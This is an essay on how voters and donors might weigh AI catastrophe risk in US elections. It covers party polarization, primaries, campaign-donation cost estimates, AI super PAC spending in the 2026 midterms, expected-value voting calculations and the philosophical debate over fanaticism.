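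No Republican in Congress voted for the 2022 climate law, the largest in American history. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy with no Democratic votes. Democrats could pass the law with a simple majority because it dealt mainly with taxes and spending. A testing rule for AI companies probably couldn't take that route, so it would need some support from both parties. The United States has also joined, left and rejoined the Paris climate agreement as the presidency changed hands, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to leave again. China would have little reason to slow its AI development in return for an American promise that might last only four years.

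This division had other causes besides people who voted on climate alone. Fossil fuel companies funded opposition to climate policy, and many Republican politicians changed their message. Voters often follow their party's lead. Mullinix's *Partisanship and Preference Formation* describes research suggesting that a Democrat may support a policy when Democrats propose it and oppose the same policy when Republicans do. If AI safety becomes known as a Democratic cause, some Republicans may turn against it without changing their minds about the technology.

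There are signs that this has begun. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, argued that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had clarified where the political factions stood. Nearly all the elected officials who quickly responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by calling for legislation were Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. That 22-point gap is much wider than the partisan gap on global warming in the late 1990s, although the questions are too different for a close comparison.

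But neither party has a clear lead on AI. In a September Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). It was the only issue in the poll on which Democrats did not lead. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people say they trusted neither party, 23% chose Democrats and 21% chose Republicans. The differences by age and sex are larger. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30, and they did much better with men than with women.

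The parties' voters also still agree on a good deal. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. They disagreed more about competition with other countries and about limiting environmental harm. Only weeks earlier, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) had reported on rising concern about AI's environmental effects, but voters who share that concern can still disagree about what the government should do.

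Seth Herd hopes to keep the issue bipartisan by concentrating on conservatives and on primaries. The Senate study suggests that AI voters are also less likely to divide the parties if they really will vote for whichever candidate is better on AI risk, Republican or Democrat. Republican senators moved toward environmentalists before elections, presumably because they thought they could win some of those votes or at least avoid losing them. They would have no such incentive on AI if every AI voter backed Democrats whatever Republicans offered.

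That is a lot to ask of someone who believes that one party threatens democracy or the right to life. It also would not stop politicians from taking sides for other reasons. Trump issued his order on state laws when hardly anyone was voting based on AI, so AI voters cannot keep the issue bipartisan just by staying quiet about it.

AI voters could also provoke an opposing group. If millions of people began voting for faster AI development because they feared China or wanted new medicines, AI might become a partisan issue like abortion. Republican and Democratic senators were about 72 points apart on abortion votes, and they did not change how they voted as elections approached. AI voters would then have little influence over individual politicians, and policy would depend almost entirely on which party won.

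### Primaries and the general election

A voter usually gives up less by choosing on AI in a primary than in a general election, as Michigan's 2026 Senate race illustrates. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* compares three Democrats seeking the nomination. Mallory McMorrow wanted the government or outside experts to review frontier models before release. Abdul El-Sayed focused on data centers and their effects on electricity and water. Haley Stevens had supported funding for the federal center that tests AI models but had mostly stayed out of negotiations over safeguards. A Democrat who cared about AI risk could vote for McMorrow without helping a Republican win the seat.

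Members of the same party can disagree about important things, so a primary voter who chose on AI alone could end up supporting a candidate whose other positions they opposed. El-Sayed, for instance, co-wrote a book in favor of Medicare for All, which would replace most private health insurance with a government program. McMorrow had a detailed plan for AI but lost the nomination to El-Sayed, who by October was running against Mike Rogers. The result doesn't show whether McMorrow's position on AI gained her votes, lost her votes or made no difference.

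A small group can make up a larger share of the voters in a primary than in a general election. Suppose 30,000 Pennsylvanians vote on AI alone. They would be about 0.4% of the 7 million people who vote in a general election, but 3% of a primary with a million voters if they all belonged to the same party. They would actually be divided between the parties, though, and Pennsylvania allows only registered members of a party to vote in its primary. The state has also usually voted in late April, when one candidate has often nearly won the nomination. People who vote on AI alone have a better chance of affecting who stays in the race if they live in one of the first states to vote.

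Under the Democrats' rules, a candidate generally needs at least 15% of the vote in a state or district to win delegates there. Votes for a candidate who cares deeply about AI but has 2% support will probably not help that candidate win the nomination. They might still persuade a leading candidate to adopt the same position on AI, if the leading candidate's campaign can tell that AI was the reason for those votes.

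Candidates may drop promises they made in a primary once they have won it. Bouton and colleagues cite research in which candidates take more extreme positions to win the nomination and then move toward the center. One of the models they cite suggests that this can help candidates even when voters think less of people who change their positions. On AI, though, a candidate could move toward the center and still be cautious. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A nominee might abandon a proposal for a long pause but would have less reason to abandon a popular testing rule.

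In the general election, a voter who chooses on AI gives up more, but the threat to switch is also more powerful. A voter who moves from A to B takes one vote from A and gives one to B, which changes the margin by two. If enough people in Pennsylvania seem likely to do this, A has a reason to support testing too. The voter might then get both the health plan and the testing rule. But the threat works only if A believes it, and if A refuses, the voter has to either give up the health plan or vote for A anyway.

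Voters can also choose a candidate based on AI policy in the primary and on the whole platform in November. This lets them influence who runs without abandoning their party. But if they always vote for their party in the general election, the nominee can drop a promise on AI after the primaries without losing their votes.

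## What a donation to a campaign buys

The Pennsylvania voter gives up almost nothing by voting and can't use the vote elsewhere, so they only have to decide whether B is better than A. A donor with $1,000 also has to compare B's campaign with other uses of the money, such as a Senate race in Ohio, a primary in either party, a malaria charity or a laboratory that studies how to control AI. Even if B is much better than A, B's campaign could be a poor use of the $1,000. Unlike a vote, money can also pay for ads that get people talking about AI, and a large enough fund can influence politicians it never spends money on, because they worry about becoming its next target.

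### The 2024 estimate, step by step

The group that backed Harris in 2024 tried to calculate what a donation would achieve. In August of that year it estimated that the best-tested programs could gain a net vote in a swing state, meaning a one-vote improvement in Harris's margin, for about a thousand to several thousand dollars. In September it settled on $2,000 and worked out the effect of giving $10 million:

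1. At $2,000 each, $10 million buys 5,000 net votes.
2. The group's polling had Trump ahead by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania. It drew a bell curve around that margin to allow for error, then measured how much of the curve had Trump winning the state by fewer than 5,000 votes.
3. It multiplied the result by 35%, its estimate of the chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election.
4. Most organizations spread their money over seven swing states. The group assumed that a quarter of the money would go to Pennsylvania and the rest to states where a dollar did less than half as much.

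By this estimate, the $10 million had a 0.16% chance of changing who became president, with a range of 0.11% to 0.46%. That result implies that the second step produced a figure of about 0.8%. A professional election modeler had told the group there was roughly a 0.7% chance that Harris would lose Pennsylvania by fewer than 10,000 votes, which is twice the margin used in the second step. Under that forecast, the donation would have been less than half as likely to change the outcome.

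The group's August article compared campaign donations with donations to the top charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Budget requests suggested that Harris would spend about $16 billion more than Trump on global health over four years. A 0.16% chance of securing that money is worth about $26 million, or $2.60 for each dollar donated. The group assumed that government aid does a tenth as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, so a campaign donation's effect on aid alone made it about a quarter as good as a donation to those charities. It then assumed that aid was 5% of what was at stake in the election, which made a campaign donation at least five times as good.

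The result depends mostly on that last assumption. If aid was a quarter of the stakes, the donation was only about as good as one to GiveWell's charities, and if aid was half, it was only half as good as one to those charities. The estimate for aid was probably too low, since it did not account for the closure of USAID.

The same method works for AI risk alone. The group expected a Harris victory to reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points. A 0.16% chance of achieving that reduction lowers the risk by one in 50,000, which would save 160,000 people alive today on average, at about $60 each. GiveWell's charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so even if the guess about Harris were 50 times too high, the donation would still save lives at a comparable cost. But if Trump was the safer candidate on AI, the donation did harm.

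Trump won Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes, or 1.7 points, exactly the margin the group had assumed. Harris would have needed Michigan and Wisconsin too, and closing all three gaps would have taken about 230,000 net votes. At $2,000 per vote, that would have cost $460 million. An extra $10 million would not have changed the result, though one election can't show whether a 0.16% chance was the right estimate.

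### What trials of campaigning found

The calculation depends heavily on the group's figure of $2,000 per net vote, which can be checked against experiments on campaign contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, all comparing voters randomly chosen for contact with voters left alone. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero, and they thought contact might persuade at most about one voter in 800. At that rate, if each conversation cost $25, a figure chosen for illustration, changing one person's vote would cost $20,000. Because a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, that is $10,000 per net vote, five times the group's figure.

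They found some exceptions. Campaigns that contacted voters months before the election changed some minds, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when they faced an opponent with unusually unpopular positions and invested in finding the voters who cared about those positions. Contact also persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

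Later studies of advertising found small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people, mostly using ads from the 2016 presidential race. On average, seeing an ad moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analyzed tests of 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads were meaningfully more persuasive than others, but it was hard to predict which. A campaign that tests its ads can therefore do better than average, unless the other side does the same.

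The Harris group could reply that it mostly recommended getting supporters to vote, not persuading undecided people. Two of its three top recommendations were a program for Americans living abroad, who lean Democratic, and radio ads to raise turnout. Trials find that contacting voters can raise turnout, but the effects tend to be smaller in presidential elections, when most interested people already plan to vote. In the largest test, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online ad program aimed at 2 million voters in five battleground states in 2020. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though they may have raised it by 0.4 points among Biden leaners and lowered it by 0.3 points among Trump leaners.

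A cost of $2,000 per net vote is plausible for a few well-run programs but too optimistic for the average campaign dollar. The group more or less agreed. It thought most political money went to ineffective organizations, and it knew of only $4 million in funding gaps that especially excited it, though it expected at least another $20 million could be put to good use. It also relied partly on research that campaign organizations keep confidential so that opponents can't copy their methods, which means an ordinary donor has to take the cost estimates on trust.

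### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February (WYSU, 2026), but it does not allow the nonprofit to spend the money on elections.

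The two networks did most of their spending early, putting $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into a single House race in New York. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats that candidates it backed were almost certain to win.

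Safe seats make a super PAC's record look better than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of its power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it, which losses in competitive races weaken. Crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

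The AI networks had little to show for their spending in close general elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) includes these races:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centers | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
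| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Public First can't take much credit for Nebraska, where Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent. The losses are also hard to interpret, because groups that favor faster AI development had spent more on Republicans, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts the groups' spending at $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. Many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their ads. In South Carolina, though, Graham's opponent attacked her over the support, calling her "Data Center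 Darline."

AI spending had mixed results in primaries too. In March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*).

### Why Alex Bores lost

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier AI companies. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Fortune puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote.

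The simplest explanation for Bores's loss is that the attack ads worked. His supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but a dollar spent attacking a candidate may do more than a dollar spent praising one. Still, Leading the Future did not celebrate, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, took that as a sign that the super PAC knew it was not responsible. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits until the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning.

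Calvin has an obvious reason to prefer that account, but others had suggested it before anyone knew the result. Seven months before the primary, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far behind the front-runners when Leading the Future singled him out, and that being its first enemy had helped him. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) reported in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he had gained support after the attacks. Some of that support may have come from the millions of dollars spent in his favor.

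AI may also have mattered less to the result than the spending suggests. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so a Democrat who worried about AI could vote for him without giving up much on that issue. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million opposing one supporter of AI regulation, and another won. Public First also missed an aim, which Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, described to Fortune as being able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

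The attack might still have helped Leading the Future if it frightened other politicians. An article republished by Encode AI cites a person familiar with the super PAC's strategy who thought another negative campaign on that scale was unlikely, which would weaken the threat. The day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

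### Money for 2028

Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), it reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup around a much more partisan plan for 2028.

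Safety groups were raising more as the midterms approached. One new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October, and another, Guardrails Alliance, reported $1.65 million in new donations. Some of the safety money comes from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which could leave many of its staff with far more to give by 2028. But the sums so far are small compared with the more than $1 billion that Harris's presidential campaign raised in 2024.

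### Other places to give

The trials suggest that money can persuade more people in a presidential primary than in the general election. A donor can also back a cautious candidate in each party's primary, and if both win, the general election matters less for AI risk. Early money could help a little-known candidate hire staff and stay in the race long enough for voters to notice, but it can't make voters like the candidate. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only American Samoa. A nominee also has to win in November, so a donor should discount a primary win by roughly half.

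A donation seems to buy a larger share of the vote in a congressional race than in a presidential one. If $10 million bought 5,000 net votes, that would be less than 0.1% of Pennsylvania's presidential vote but more than 1.5% of the roughly 300,000 votes in a typical House race. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) that ads have much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. A testing law also needs votes in Congress, whoever is president. But a House member is one of 435 and has none of a president's powers, so a donor needs a reason to think a particular seat matters, such as the member's place on the committee that writes AI bills.

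A donor could instead fund AI safety research, which avoids the risk of backing the wrong candidate or losing the election, although companies can ignore the results. At $300,000 a year for each researcher, $10 million would fund about 33 for a year. Nobody has measured how much 33 researchers reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so any estimate of their effect is as uncertain as the one for a president. A donor could also save some money for lobbying to defend B's testing rule after the election. A reader of the Harris group's post asked whether AI companies would simply persuade Democrats to drop safety rules, as they had helped do with SB 1047 in California.

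The group thought the election had two advantages over research. It could attract money from people who did not worry about AI, and it had a deadline, while most research projects could wait three months. The deadline is a weak argument in December 2026, because a donor can fund research now and choose among candidates in 2027, when their positions are clearer. But for a little-known candidate, the earliest money may be the most useful.

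### Limits, disclosure and reputation

In 2025–26, federal law let an individual give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The limit rises with inflation and will probably be slightly higher for 2028. At $2,000 per net vote, the maximum donation for the general election buys fewer than two votes. Donors who want to give more can fund super PACs, but candidates usually get more for their money because television stations must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election. Foreign citizens can't donate unless they are permanent US residents.

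Campaigns must publicly report the names of people who give more than $200, and online platforms such as ActBlue and WinRed report even smaller donations. A donation can therefore remain publicly linked to someone for years. Some members of the Harris group stayed anonymous, mostly because they feared having a public partisan record under a Trump administration. The group also acknowledged that its campaign could make people who work on AI safety look partisan and reduce their influence if Trump won, which he did. It thought the risk was worth taking. That is probably true for a retired teacher, but someone who hopes to test frontier models for the next administration, or to advise Republicans and Democrats on a bill, has more to lose.

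A donor's reputation can also hurt the candidate. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a newcomer who wanted to prevent pandemics, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn's rivals criticized the spending, and he lost by a wide margin. Six months later Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Flynn had done nothing wrong, but many people now know of him only because of who paid for his ads.

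## How to weigh AI risk against the other issues

Unlike a donor, who can split money among several causes, the voter in Pennsylvania has only one vote, so they have to measure AI risk and A's health plan on the same scale. The most direct way to decide is to estimate how much difference the choice of president would make on each issue, add up the differences, and vote for whoever comes out ahead.

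### What one vote is worth

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can be rational for people who care about others, even though one vote almost never changes the result. A vote is like a lottery ticket that pays out to the whole country. Its value is:

*chance of deciding the election × (difference on health + difference on the economy + difference on AI risk + …)*

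Each difference is how much better off people would be under one candidate than under the rival. It is negative on any issue where the rival is better.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the first part of the formula for the 2008 election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need its electors by the chance that the state's vote would then be a tie. They took both from 10,000 simulated elections based on polls from late October. The winner had an 18% chance of needing California's 55 electors, but so many people vote there that the chance of a tie was then only about 1 in 100 million. The winner had a less than 1% chance of needing New Hampshire's electors, but the chance of a tie was then 1 in 70,000.

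The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Hampshire and three other states the chance was about 1 in 10 million, and in California, New York and Texas it was closer to 1 in a billion. A tie would lead to a recount, but Gelman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that allowing for recounts hardly changes such estimates.

Pennsylvania has since become more important. Gelman (2016) put the chance that one vote there would decide the election at 1 in 2 million. Neyman (2024) estimated 1 in 3 million in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*. When he repeated the calculation a week before election day, with the race still close, he got about 1 in 1 million.

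These chances are tiny, but a president affects a huge number of people. Toby Ord has a short proof, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The proof applies only if the election has a single level, unlike the electoral college, and the result isn't a foregone conclusion. If twice as many people vote, the chance roughly halves, but the president also governs about twice as many people. Ord concludes that voting is worthwhile roughly when the better candidate's victory is worth more to the average citizen than voting costs the voter. By this rule, voting is worthwhile if the victory is worth $200 to the average citizen and the voter values the hour it takes to vote at $30.

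The chance that one vote decides the election can help someone decide whether to vote, or how long to spend studying the candidates, but it doesn't affect how they should rank the issues. Suppose A's policies on ordinary issues would save a million more lives than B's, while B's AI policy would save 12 million more on average than A's. If the chance is 1 in 3 million, a vote for A is worth a third of a life on ordinary issues and a vote for B is worth four lives on AI. In California, where the chance is 1 in a billion, the figures are 0.001 and 0.012, so AI still counts 12 times as much.

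### Four factors in the risk difference

To fill in the AI part of the sum, a voter needs the risk difference, which nobody can look up. It is easier to estimate in pieces:

1. How likely is it that the decisive period for AI falls within the next president's term?
2. If it does, how likely is it that the president's choices matter?
3. If they matter, how likely is it that the two candidates would choose differently?
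4. If they would, by how many percentage points would the better choice lower the chance of a catastrophe?

Multiplying the four answers gives the risk difference. Two people who reach opposite conclusions can then see which answer they disagree about. For example, one may expect superhuman AI in 2030 and the other in 2050, while both think a president could do a lot about it.

Each answer has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. The second question is therefore about a world in which AI is already approaching a decisive stage. In that world the president would probably receive constant warnings and have officials inside the companies, so a 5% estimate based on how rarely presidents change the course of a technology may be far too low. On the third question, it is easy to guess too high. A and B disagree about testing today, but a frightening incident could push both toward the same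 emergency measures, as events pushed the Trump administration toward reviewing models before release.

The four factors also leave out early preparation. If the decisive period comes after 2033, the next president could still help by training inspectors or negotiating with China. Suppose a voter sees a 40% chance that the period comes that late, a 10% chance that early preparation would then matter, and a 20% chance that the candidates would prepare differently. If better preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, this adds 0.008 percentage points to the risk difference.

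### A worked example

Suppose that ordinary issues favor A by one million lives and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. One million divided by 8.2 billion is about 0.012%, so the candidates break even if the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.012 percentage points lower under B than under A. If the difference is larger, B is the better choice.

Two invented voters, one worried about AI and one skeptical, answer the four questions:

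| | Worried voter | Skeptical voter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive period falls in the term | 50% | 10% |
| President's choices matter | 30% | 10% |
| Candidates would choose differently | 20% | 10% |
| Better choice lowers the risk by | 5 points | 1 point |
| **Risk difference** | **0.15 points** | **0.001 points** |
| **Lives saved on average** | **12.3 million** | **82,000** |

The worried voter's risk difference is about 12 times the break-even point, so they should vote for B. The skeptical voter's is about a twelfth of it, so they should vote for A. Neither voter's answers are absurd. Each of the worried voter's answers is only two to five times as high as the skeptic's, but together they make the risk difference 150 times as large.

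Smaller changes can also reverse the decision. If the worried voter halved all four answers, the risk difference would fall to about 0.009 points, just below the break-even point. Nobody can estimate the fourth answer to within a factor of two, so even a careful voter should treat the result as a rough guide.

The method is still useful for checking other people's guesses. The group that backed Harris in 2024 guessed that if AGI arrived before 2032, she would lower the chance of catastrophe by five points, a figure that combines the last three factors. If the second and third factors are the worried voter's 30% and 20%, the better choice would have to lower the risk by 83 points, more than twice the 35% risk the group saw under Trump. The group must therefore have thought it very likely that the president's choices would matter and that Harris and Trump would choose differently. It could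 have defended both beliefs, but they were hard to see because it gave only a single number for each candidate.

The million lives on the other side deserve as much scrutiny. If A would keep a foreign aid program that B would close, and the Lancet study's projection of 14 million deaths is right, the break-even point rises to 0.17 points, and even the worried voter should choose A. A voter can convert money into lives at roughly $10 million per life, the amount US agencies spend to save one, so a tax plan that makes Americans $500 billion better off counts as 50,000 lives. Free elections and civil liberties are much harder to convert, but leaving them out for that reason treats them as worthless.

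The break-even point is higher for smaller catastrophes. If AI helped someone make a virus that killed 50 million people, the break-even point for preventing that attack would be two percentage points, more than 160 times as high as for extinction. A voter who worries mainly about such attacks therefore needs much stronger evidence that B would prevent them.

### Doubts about the direction and the size

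The worried voter has assumed that B is definitely safer. If they are only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the risk difference falls from 0.15 points to 0.03. That is two and a half times the break-even point, so they should still vote for B. At 54% confidence, the difference is about at the break-even point.

Being wrong could also do more harm than being right does good. Suppose B's testing rule would lower the risk by 0.15 points if it works but raise it by 0.3 points if it drives AI development to a country with no safeguards. A voter who is 60% sure it would work should expect the rule to raise the risk by 0.03 points on average. Someone who favors faster development because of China may be making this calculation, and the worried voter can't refute it just by saying that extinction would be terrible.

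A voter may also be unsure how large the risk difference is. If they think the worried and skeptical answers are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.076 points, six times the break-even point. One result is about 12 times the break-even point and the other about a twelfth of it, but they don't cancel out, because choosing the candidate with the lower AI risk would save far more lives if the higher estimate were right than it would lose if the lower one were. Even a voter who gives the worried answers only a 10% chance of being right gets 0.016 points, slightly above the break-even point.

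This gives the highest estimate a lot of influence, and people can raise an estimate by being careless. A voter should ask why they give the worried answers a 10% chance rather than 1%, since 1% would put the result below the break-even point. They should also discount the average for their doubt about which candidate is safer. At 60% confidence that B is safer, an even split between the two sets of answers gives 0.015 points, close enough to the break-even point that the voter could reasonably choose either candidate.

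### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

AI risk outweighs less when a voter counts only people alive today. If the voter also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, the break-even point falls to 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. The skeptical voter's risk difference is ten times that, so B would then be the better choice even for the skeptic.

Fanaticism is philosophers' term for letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else, and some of them defend it. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 and two charities to choose from. One hands out bed nets against malaria and would certainly save a life. The other researches a form of matter that may someday run computer simulations of human minds, allowing infinitely many happy lives. The research will almost certainly fail, but infinitely many lives multiplied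 by any chance above zero come to more than one life. Wilkinson defines fanaticism using only finite benefits, as the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some benefit so large that a gamble on it with that probability is better.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling of absurdity, but it is also a reason to distrust people's guesses about how much a testing rule would lower the chance of extinction.

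*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. The next ticket gives 100 years, and its chance of working is again 0.1% lower. Each trade looks worth making, since the reward grows tenfold and the odds barely change. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

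Every theory about such choices has to accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes allows people to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in the odds. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid has to deny that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

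A voter who wants to avoid recklessness has a few ways to do it.

The voter could put a limit on value, so that disasters stop getting proportionally worse beyond a certain size. Suppose extinction counts as only 1,000 times as bad as a million deaths, even if future generations are included. The break-even point is then 0.1 points, so the worried voter still chooses B and the skeptic still chooses A. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially hard to believe, since each additional year of suffering seems to matter as much as the last. A limit also makes the value of an action depend on remote events. The voter might need to know how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies to know how much it matters to help people today.

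AI risk counts for more if a voter is cautious, because cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and extinction is the worst one in the comparison. A voter would need an extreme appetite for risk to ignore a small chance of an enormous harm.

**Ignoring very small probabilities** is the most natural response, but it has a strange effect on voting. With the worried voter's numbers and a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election, one vote for B has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. A voter who ignored any chance below 1 in a billion would ignore AI risk but still count A's health plan, because a vote for A has a 1 in 3 million chance of putting that plan into effect. The chance of deciding the election would then no longer affect every issue equally. A voter who ignored any chance below 1 in a million would have no reason to vote on either issue.

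Whether a probability is below the limit also depends on how the voter describes the outcome. They could treat extinction as one outcome or divide it into extinction by a virus, by hacked weapons and by a hundred other routes, each less likely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which sets aside only the extreme outcomes whose combined probability is very low. But that version wouldn't let most voters ignore AI risk. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance couldn't set it aside as very unlikely, even if their own vote barely changes that chance.

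This debate is unresolved. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither an argument by Beckstead and Thomas nor one by Wilkinson persuasive. Petra Kosonen argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities and still have reason to care about the far future, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

Voters who count only people alive today can mostly avoid the problem. The worried voter's 0.15 percentage points is about 1 in 670, slightly more than an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade. People routinely weigh risks of this size against what they would have to give up to avoid them. Few think it fanatical to wear a seat belt, but Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper points out that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on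 the way to the shops.

Voters who count trillions of future people would need to know whether B's testing rule made the world safer or more dangerous even if the difference in risk were one in a million, and no evidence about presidents is that precise. They would also be easy to manipulate, because any candidate could win their votes by describing a larger future. A voter can give future generations great weight and still refuse to act on differences too small to detect.

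### A disqualifying rule

Voters who would prefer not to multiply guesses could decide in advance that certain positions on AI rule a candidate out, and then judge the remaining candidates on everything else.

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops has developed a rule of this kind in its voting guidance, *Forming Consciences for Faithful Citizenship*. The bishops created the guidance in 1976 and last reissued it in 2015. Catholic Review reports that they have committed to updating it in 2027 for the next presidential election. In their introduction to the guidance, the bishops write that they don't intend to tell Catholics whom to vote for or against.

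The Catholic bishops quoted in Catholic News Agency's *What does the Catholic Church say about voting* write that a candidate's position on one issue "is not sufficient to guarantee a voter's support". But they say a voter may disqualify a candidate who promotes an intrinsically evil act, meaning one that is wrong whatever the circumstances or reasons. Their examples include legal abortion and racist behavior.

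The rule has an exception. A Catholic may never vote for such a candidate in order to support the evil act, but one who rejects the candidate's position may still vote for them for other morally grave reasons. Fox (2026), in *New Catholic Bishops Voting Guides*, traces this exception to a 2004 memorandum by Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who required "proportionate reasons". If every candidate fails the test, *Making moral choices* allows voters to refuse to vote for any of them or to choose the one who seems less likely to advance the bad position and more likely to do good elsewhere. Voters should also consider a candidate's character and ability to influence the issue, which is much like asking whether a president's choices would matter.

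Catholic Moral Theology's *Faithful Citizenship Friday* asks how this rule fits with the bishops' rejection of single-issue voting. Even if a position on one issue can only lose a candidate a vote and never win one, that issue may still decide the vote, because with only two serious candidates, ruling out one leaves the other or nobody. The exception for grave reasons partly answers this objection, but a voter who uses it has to weigh the bad position against everything else, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

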